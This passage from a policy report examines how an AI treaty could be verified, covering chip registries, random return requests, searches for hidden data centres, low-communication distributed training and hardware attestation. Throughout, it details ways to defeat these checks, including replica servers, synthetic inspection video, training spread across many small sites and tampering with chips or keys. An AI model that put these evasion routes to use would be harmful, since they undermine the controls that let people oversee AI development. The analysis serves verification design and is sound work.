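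Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is small for this industry. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. But a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the method cannot track chips in crates or warehouses. A chip in a covert project could also stay offline. The verifier would learn only that a registered chip had stopped replying, and would have to send someone to find out why.

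### Sending someone to look

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of finding out. The table gives their ratings and, for each method, one way to defeat it.

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count chips and check serial numbers | High | Dummy servers with copied labels |
| Remote video | Fixed cameras send live pictures to an auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
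| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Staged rooms or equipment |
| Random return request | The owner ships chosen chips to the verifier within 24 to 48 hours | High | Serial numbers moved to other chips |

Visits are expensive and intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. Remote cameras are cheaper once installed. Each camera would digitally sign its images and be in view of at least one other camera, which would record anyone tampering with it. During a video walkthrough, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a new code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording or synthetic video as live.

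Random returns are new to export control and look quite promising. If an owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips and the verifier asks for 50 at random, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. If the owner has moved only 1 per cent, the chance is about 40 per cent. The burden is modest, since data centres already swap out broken chips and BIS could lend replacements.

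Meeting the deadline is only limited evidence, though, because a smuggler might bring a chip back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong place. They would also have owners deliver the chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. China is unlikely to accept this for its own chips, so a treaty would need neutral delivery sites.

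Inspectors can be fooled even when they check servers in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

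Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works. In the strongest version of this test, inspectors switch on a chip and have it sign a message. But the signature relies on the same secret key as the delay test, so a smuggler who could copy keys might defeat both.

### Missing from the records, or hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The total is now higher because factories have kept producing chips since then.

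The fact that a chip's owner is unknown is not evidence of a covert project, because Epoch AI relies largely on public information, and a university or a small cloud company may never have announced what it bought. Its supplier may know where the chips went. A hidden chip is one that somebody deliberately conceals from a verifier, and so far there has been no international verifier. Nobody knows how many of the unattributed chips their owners would declare if a treaty required it.

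Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit may be too low, because a company that bought chips may no longer have them. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million, although it looked only for large facilities. So the public record does not show the location of most chips with a known owner.

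### What the smuggling cases reveal

Knowing who bought AI chips can leave open how many they bought and where the chips went, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows. NVIDIA co-founder Jensen Huang told congressional committees on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang agreed by the end of an 11-hour interview that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted there, though Huang may not have meant Megaspeed's. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that, according to the committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed. A chip registry would have made that number quick to look up.

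NVIDIA says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and never received a formal warning from the government. Investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records the month before. On 8 December 2026, Holt reported criminal charges against an executive who had worked with Megaspeed (*DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*, 2026).

Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying the American network NBC, reported that the servers and technology in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion. MIRI's figures imply a price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, so that sum would buy about 80,000 of them, though some of the money would go to the servers' other parts. Cases like these give only a minimum for total smuggling, since prosecutors can count only what they discover. They also involve private smugglers trying to evade a government,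 whereas under a treaty the smuggler might be a government with its own customs officers and courier planes.

### What American law would require

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some means of revealing illegal diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could hide evidence of diversion before a scheduled visit.

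The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately called them feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing, but the H100 prototype and the company's own work on location software support Foster's account.

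By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bill's text, released on 8 December, included new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

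NVIDIA's software estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs, and NVIDIA plans to introduce it on its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to use it, so smugglers can decline. Requiring it by law could fix this for exported chips but would still fall short of what a treaty needs. The committee's text covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, which leaves out the large stock inside the United States. China would also have little reason to trust location reports from an American company's servers.

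### Old chips and Chinese chips

Under an agreement, owners would first have to declare the chips already in use. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start immediately if given access, and that a secondary processor beside an older chip might later report the chip's location. To look for undeclared chips, the verifier could subtract the number of chips scrapped from the number produced and compare the result with the number declared. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips are tracked, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

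The initial count would have to be very accurate. An error of 1 per cent in a stock of 20.2 million is 202,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they could complete 10^27 FLOP in under five months, though a cluster of that size would be hard to hide. MIRI's much lower cap would require a far more accurate count, because about a hundred H100s could be enough to exceed it, and that is only five chips in every million. No inventory of this kind is likely to be that accurate, so a registry could do much to support a high cap but could not enforce a low one by itself.

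For AI chips made in China, getting inspectors into the plants would be harder than finding the plants. Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, produces with older lithography machines. A registry built from the records of TSMC and NVIDIA would miss these chips, so inspectors would also need to count wafers and rejects at SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. The verifier would therefore know which plants to inspect. If China refused access, MIRI's draft would require production to halt at any plant that the verifier could not track.

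This advantage may not last. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few firms dominate chip manufacturing is running out. The more ambitious checks, such as counting operations on the chip itself, may need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari thinks the concentration may last only about that long. The defence bill would also push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. That may slow China's factories for a while, but it also gives China another reason to build a supply chain that no foreign inspector has seen.

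## Could a hidden data centre be found?

A chip missing from the register can sit in storage unnoticed for years, but to train a large model, its owner has to house it with many others, power and cool them, and hire people to maintain them. These activities leave signs that a verifier can look for without knowing where any particular chip went. Smaller sites leave fainter signs, so the value of a search depends on how small a site would be enough to break the agreement.

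### Heat, power, purchases and people

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre has cooling equipment around it or on its roof. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers at Epoch AI use this equipment to map data centres. They find sites through news, building permits and other public documents, then count the cooling fans in satellite pictures. They estimate a site's power use from the number and size of its fans, and the number of chips from the power use. The true cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, but the method is still accurate enough to follow the growth of a site like Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which uses 691 megawatts (MW).

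Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly as much power at three in the morning as at noon. The electricity company's records would show this, but a foreign verifier needs the company's cooperation to see them. A government running a covert project is unlikely to allow that.

Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers' documents could also help reveal a hidden site, because data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips. Purchase records can reveal quantities too small for a satellite to detect. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. However, C4ADS drew on Chinese government records, and a secret military project would probably keep its purchases out of any records that outsiders can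 read.

Finally, large sites need staff. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour and need technicians around the clock. A site with 100 chips would have one every three weeks, so occasional visits would be enough.

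### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how these signs weaken as a site shrinks. They assume roughly one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a slightly higher figure, about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. The failure intervals in the table are calculated from Meta's failure rate.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling equipment | A failure about every |
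|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Same type as at 10,000, on a much larger scale | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on a hospital or hotel | 2 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 3 weeks |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but a lot of cooling. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers next to a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

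Cooling equipment is of little use as a clue at 1,000 chips, because air-cooled units are sufficient and many supermarkets and offices have them too. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by a type of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside, and they need access to the other state's airspace.

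Power draw also becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power day and night, so power draw alone doesn't identify an AI site. Still, inspectors visiting ten sites a day could cover 1,325 data centres in under five months. At 0.1 MW, the candidates include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone, and inspecting a million buildings at the same rate would take about 270 years.

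Pictures and power records work best together, because a site that looks ordinary may still use far too much electricity. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country. Intercepting communications probably adds little, since the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building.

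Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

### How solid is the 10-megawatt figure?

The figure is based largely on one piece of open research, a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. In the available sample, it identified every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

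The four misses are weak evidence that the classifier cannot detect small sites. Even if it detected a quarter of them, it would still miss all four in a sample like this about 32 per cent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where detection fails could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects.

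But recognising a data centre is easier than finding one. A classifier is given sites to classify, whereas Epoch AI's researchers first have to learn where to look, and they warn that they may miss many sites below 100 MW. A classifier can also scan a whole country, but if it wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of a million buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other evidence.

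All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They add that this is the least studied part of the problem and that the uncertainty is large. A site could also be hidden on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge this a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, but one that verifiers cannot dismiss.

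### Which limits could a search enforce?

Whether a search for sites above 10 MW is any use depends on how fast a smaller site could break the rules. At 40 per cent of full speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

For 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, the answer is 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The formula lets a patient cheat use as few chips as it likes, but very long runs make little sense. Someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget will overtake them. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

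T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

The growth rates are yearly and expressed as natural logarithms. Each year, chips now deliver 1.37 times as much computing per dollar, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. At these rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty the three would grow by 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year respectively, which makes T about 740 days. The last column of the table shows how many chips would be enough to finish in that time.

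| Proposed ban on runs above | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | About 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | About 400 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 290 days | About 40,000 |

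A search for hidden data centres could do a lot to enforce the 10^27 limit. A party breaking the limit would need to run about 40,000 chips in one place for two years. Sites become hard to spot below about 10,000 chips, so one this large would have to be well concealed to escape detection. With 100,000 chips the run would take 290 days, which still gives the verifier some time, and a new site may be visible during construction.

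The 10^25 FLOP limit is too low for searches alone to enforce. A site with 1,000 chips could reach it in 290 days, and from outside it would look like a hotel or a hospital. Searches would still help by discouraging 10,000-chip sites, which could reach the limit in a month. A smaller site takes longer, which leaves more time for an informant or an intercepted message to expose it.

Searching for hidden data centres would do almost nothing to enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. A thousand chips could reach it in a month, a hundred in less than ten months, and forty in two years. The parties would have to enforce the limit mostly by tracking chips and learning from insiders.

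A successful treaty would also make searching harder. At today's pace of progress, a 10^27 FLOP training run has to finish in four and a half months to be worthwhile, which takes about 210,000 chips. If the treaty slowed progress, a two-year run would be worthwhile, and it would need a site only a fifth of the size. Better algorithms would also mean that the limits had to be lowered to keep dangerous models out of reach.

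### How much could China hide?

For its plan of July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI compute China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. Its 80 per cent interval was 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, assuming that China competently diverts chips starting a year before a deal and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says that the two governments would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these would be in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the post says the governments would trace the others through the records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

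The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. Even the low end is enough for a 10^27 run, so a covert project of the expected size could break every limit in the table.

The AI Futures Project worries less about a hidden data centre than one might expect, because it compares the covert project's compute with everyone else's. In the covert-project branch of its scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million are used openly for AI research. With 1/200 of the compute, the hidden project would fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, by which time the plan is supposed to have produced trustworthy AI.

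The weak point is the assumption that compute will remain the main ingredient. The plan would publish nearly all AI research, so the covert project could use the open companies' new methods. The plan's defenders answer that it would steer progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. That would help, but a discovery that let someone build superintelligence with far less compute would still remove much of the 200-fold advantage. One participant in a discussion of the plan pointed out that keeping such a discovery secret might not be enough either, because if each country had inspectors in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn of it and either could use it covertly.

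The estimate also depends on the meaning of "unambiguous evidence", which excludes suspicions, rumours and gaps in the records that the United States might or might not act on. It covers only the diversion, not the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The AI Futures Project's team thinks that a covert project of this size would very likely come to light by 2040. They are less sure without future tools, such as reliable lie detectors and better ways to check AI work privately. A lie detector would be of little use if a government refused to let its officials take the test. The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

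Smugglers may already have diverted a larger share of chips than the AI Futures Project's 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count matched an H100, this would be 1.4 to 8 per cent of the total. The comparison is rough, because the smugglers had longer than a year and faced much weaker enforcement than they would under the plan, but it suggests that the AI Futures Project's interval depends heavily on the new policies working.

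Epoch AI's work also offers some reassurance that diversion on this scale does not go unnoticed, since indictments and press investigations provided evidence for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. However, a verifier who knows that chips are missing still has to find them.

Counting the chips China has left would not establish whether some had been diverted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a stock of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as a separate estimate, but claims confidence only in the order of magnitude. A diversion of 200,000 would be about 7 per cent of that stock, too small to notice in a total that might be wrong by a factor of several.

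### Would somebody talk?

People can reveal what cameras can't, such as what the chips inside an ordinary building are for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors. According to the paper, these methods should be ready in less than a year, whereas many of the technical ones need long development. These human methods also require no change to the chips already in use.

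A large secret project gives more people the chance to talk. If each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 such people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. So human sources work better against big sites than small ones, as satellites do.

A state can lower each person's 1 per cent chance of exposing the project by choosing loyal people, watching them and punishing their families. Everyone on the project faces the same pressure, so their decisions are not independent. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the 200-person project has only an 18 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Even the vast Soviet biological weapons programme produced no defector with firm evidence until 1989.

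Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but low against states. Payments can help against private groups. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply this model to violations of chip export controls, and Rahman would extend it to unauthorised training runs. Under a treaty, informants would also need somewhere safe to go, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers protection to researchers who report secret projects.

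### Training spread over many small sites

So far, the covert project has had all its chips in one place, because ordinary training requires fast links between them. The chips process different pieces of data and constantly combine the results, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. A newer family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then compress their changes, exchange them and average them before the next round. In principle, a connection of 100 megabits per second is enough, which is slower than the average American home download speed.

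Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training could be done across sites that each stay below the treaty draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A simulated run may last up to two years. The table's last column gives the amount of well-planned, centralised training that would produce an equally good model.

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent centralised training |
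|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The first figure in the last column is above 10^24 because two full sites slightly overshoot the target.)

Large distributed runs waste much of their compute. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. A small site also lacks the memory for a large model, so a cheating party has to train one that is too small for the compute used. Because of these losses, a centralised run could match the result of a 10^26 FLOP distributed run with about a fifth of the compute.

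The evidence is strongest for the smallest runs in the table. The largest published distributed training run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit in MIRI's draft, and matched the quality of an older Meta model of similar size. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much computation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. The simulation also assumes that the cheat has enough good training data. Rahman considers the prices of the largest runs uncertain but is confident that distributed training can get past existing and proposed thresholds. The simulation does not reach all of those thresholds, because its largest run is a tenth of the 10^27 limit that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose.

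MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responds by changing the draft treaty's registration rule, which originally counted only processing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a fairly large model and remain unregistered. The new rule also requires registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half and requires about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

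However, the change does little to help enforce MIRI's own 10^24 limit. The two sites in the cheapest version of that run have 16 H100s each, so they already comply with the new memory rule.

MIRI also argues that secrecy would be almost impossible because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and some of the technicians would talk. But in Rahman's simulation, even a run of 10^26 FLOP would need fewer than 5,000 sites, while 10^25 would need 34 and 10^24 would need two. MIRI's argument is persuasive for the largest runs, which would also involve billions of dollars in purchases that investigators could trace, but it is much weaker for runs that a handful of people could maintain.

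Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work and has more confidence in a chip registry with location checks, rating it highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Distributed training is inefficient and needs extra chips, so more chips would have to go missing from the registry. Rahman rates short-notice inspections moderately effective against both. Finding one site may lead inspectors to the others, but they should visit all the suspected sites at once, since some newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

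Ansari warns that frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Under a 10^24 limit, this has largely happened already, because a hundred chips in one container could exceed the limit without distributed training. Under a 10^27 limit, a violator would still need a building big enough to look for, because nobody has yet shown that many small sites could replace a large one.

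## Can a chip report honestly on its own use?

Heat and power use, measured from outside a building, can show that chips are running but not what they are computing. The chips handle all the code and data, so their own records could be the most detailed evidence available to a verifier. In principle, software alone could prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing its content, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* calls such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI work. Having the chip sign a statement about what it did would take far less computation, but the chip belongs to the prover, which makes the statement harder to trust.

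### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation relies on the secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip and the matching public key in the chip registry. When the chip starts, a small permanent program runs first. It loads the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, only if the firmware has an approved signature. This is called secure boot. The chip also "measures" the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.

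The verifier then sends the chip a random number, as in the location check, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. Because the random number is new each time, the prover can't reuse an old report. Ansari, whose April 2026 survey rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms, notes that the H100 already has the main parts: a built-in key, secure boot and signed reports.

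A successful check shows the verifier that a known chip started approved software. It doesn't show what the chip did next unless the software keeps a record, and the prover might swap the software after the check. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting reports at random times, or building in a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier also needs the correct hash. If it distrusts the manufacturer to supply this, the verifier and prover could work out the hash together by simulating an honest start-up.

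### What attestation could support

The table lists the main proposals that build on attestation, with Ansari's ratings. "Needs research" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Proposal | What it would show or prevent | On existing chips? | Maturity, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Shows that agreed code ran on agreed data | Partly | Needs research for treaty use |
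| Usage log | Shows how much computing a chip did, and for what | Basic counters only | Needs research |
| Expiring licence | Stops a chip from working normally without renewal | No, though the H100 has some of the parts | Needs research |
| Connection limit | Stops chips from forming large clusters | Only with outside equipment | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Could do all of the above | Perhaps, in a weaker form | Needs research |

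A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. After both sides had inspected the program that would run there, the prover could load a model and the verifier could load a test. Only the signed result would come out. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But in April 2025 the environments on NVIDIA's chips did not support work spread over several chips, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so Ansari considers the technology better suited to small, separate checks.

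To create a usage log, the chip's firmware would sign a certificate for each job, recording the job's code, data and resulting model. A prover could hand over the harmless certificates and delete the others, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip also count the certificates it signs, which would reveal whether any were missing. Detecting a misleading certificate is harder. A prover could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary output data, and nobody has yet worked out how to detect this reliably.

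A simpler log would only count operations. The H100 has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits over the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that such circuits would be too small to hold proper defences.

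Licences could stop violations as well as record them. Under offline licensing, a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence ran out. A thousand smuggled H100s would then do the work of ten, and at 40 per cent utilisation would need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. However, the smugglers could use the chips normally until the licences expired. A thousand chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit, on three-month licences, but only a quarter of the limit on one-week licences. The verifier would also have to know which chips were missing, or it would go on renewing their licences.

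Whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres, which makes this proposal highly contentious politically. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors everything those chips send. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

Connection limits would allow chips to have fast links only within a fixed group. One proposal, from a consultation by the American export-control agency BIS, would cap traffic with chips outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second. This would once have made large training runs impractical. But the low-communication training methods that Rahman studied can work at 100 megabits per second, one-eightieth of the proposed cap. The cap would make a cheat's training less efficient but would not prevent it.

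### A guard inside the box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor. It could count operations, encrypt results and exchange signed messages with the processors in other enclosures. Together, the processors could confirm that a model was trained with less than a set number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also confirm a chip's approximate location.

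If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret key, and the chip could no longer sign reports. In a stricter version, the enclosure would also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The system is "flexible" because the parties could change its rules through software updates. They might require an update every three months, for example, and have the guarantee processor block any chip that missed one. The parties could use the system only to gather evidence, or have it block forbidden work automatically. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states that must all agree.

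Existing data centres might use a rougher version. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofitted hardware, firmware changes and software changes as well as new chips. For instance, the network card that connects a server to other servers could act as its guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. This would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

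Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security and good verification software to take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down. Even with better engineering, a guarantee processor might confirm that a model searched a program for security flaws, but it could not confirm whether the user wanted to repair them or exploit them.

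### Who might cheat with the chip?

Most security hardware protects its owner against outsiders. A chip that reports on its own use has to be reliable even if its owner wants to cheat, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out, and perhaps even if its designer does.

Suppose China is checking an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips. American companies designed and operate the chips, so the United States could have arranged for false reports before the chips were made. If the United States is checking the same chips in a Chinese data centre, it has to worry that China has tampered with them, while China has to worry that the designer left a hidden way to spy on the chips or turn them off. To check Huawei chips in China, the United States would have to trust a Chinese designer, manufacturer and operator.

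The US standards agency's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (NIST, 2025) similarly distinguishes hidden changes to a chip's circuits, which mostly enter during design and manufacture, from attempts to extract secrets by measuring the chip from outside, which mostly come later, when it is in use. A treaty chip would have to withstand both, possibly from different governments.

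Security features in commercial chips have repeatedly failed. In 2020, according to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had failures in secure boot. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's hardware security and confidential computing technologies. Certification is therefore weak evidence that a chip would resist a government with a large laboratory and months to attack it.

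Chip security has improved in some cases. The publicly known ways to get around secure boot on an iPhone now work only on phones that haven't been updated in years. But those are only the public methods, and an intelligence agency would keep its own methods secret.

Flaws in a chip's circuits are especially costly because the manufacturer usually can't fix them with an update. Replacing the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, at $30,000 each, would cost about $600 billion. States would probably keep using the flawed chips and rely more on other checks.

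### Tampering that leaves a trace

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding one also responds, for instance by erasing the key. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), either is difficult to build around an AI chip because cooling and fast data links have to pass through the wall. There was also little evidence at the time that tamper-proofing works in practice.

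Ansari argues that a chip's defences don't have to work perfectly. For companies and criminal groups, they need only make cheating more expensive than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the defences of a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be slow and costly. The aim would be to make such an effort leave evidence for inspectors, much as the IAEA relies on seals and cameras without claiming that nobody can break them.

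This argument works well if an agreement sets a high limit on training, but it is less convincing for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could reach in about 290 days. A state might well be willing to open a hundred chips by hand, and it might have to break into only one to steal a protected model.

### Looking for a hidden circuit

A state that wants to compromise many chips would do better to tamper with them before they leave the factory. A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits. It might make the chip report too few operations, leak data, or stop working on command. *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, identifies three stages at which someone could add a trojan: design, fabrication, and final assembly and testing.

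To look for trojans, inspectors can pick finished chips at random, remove their layers one by one and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They then compare the pictures with the agreed design. This destroys the chip, so they can do it only to a sample. If they examine a fraction p of all chips, and n chips are compromised, then

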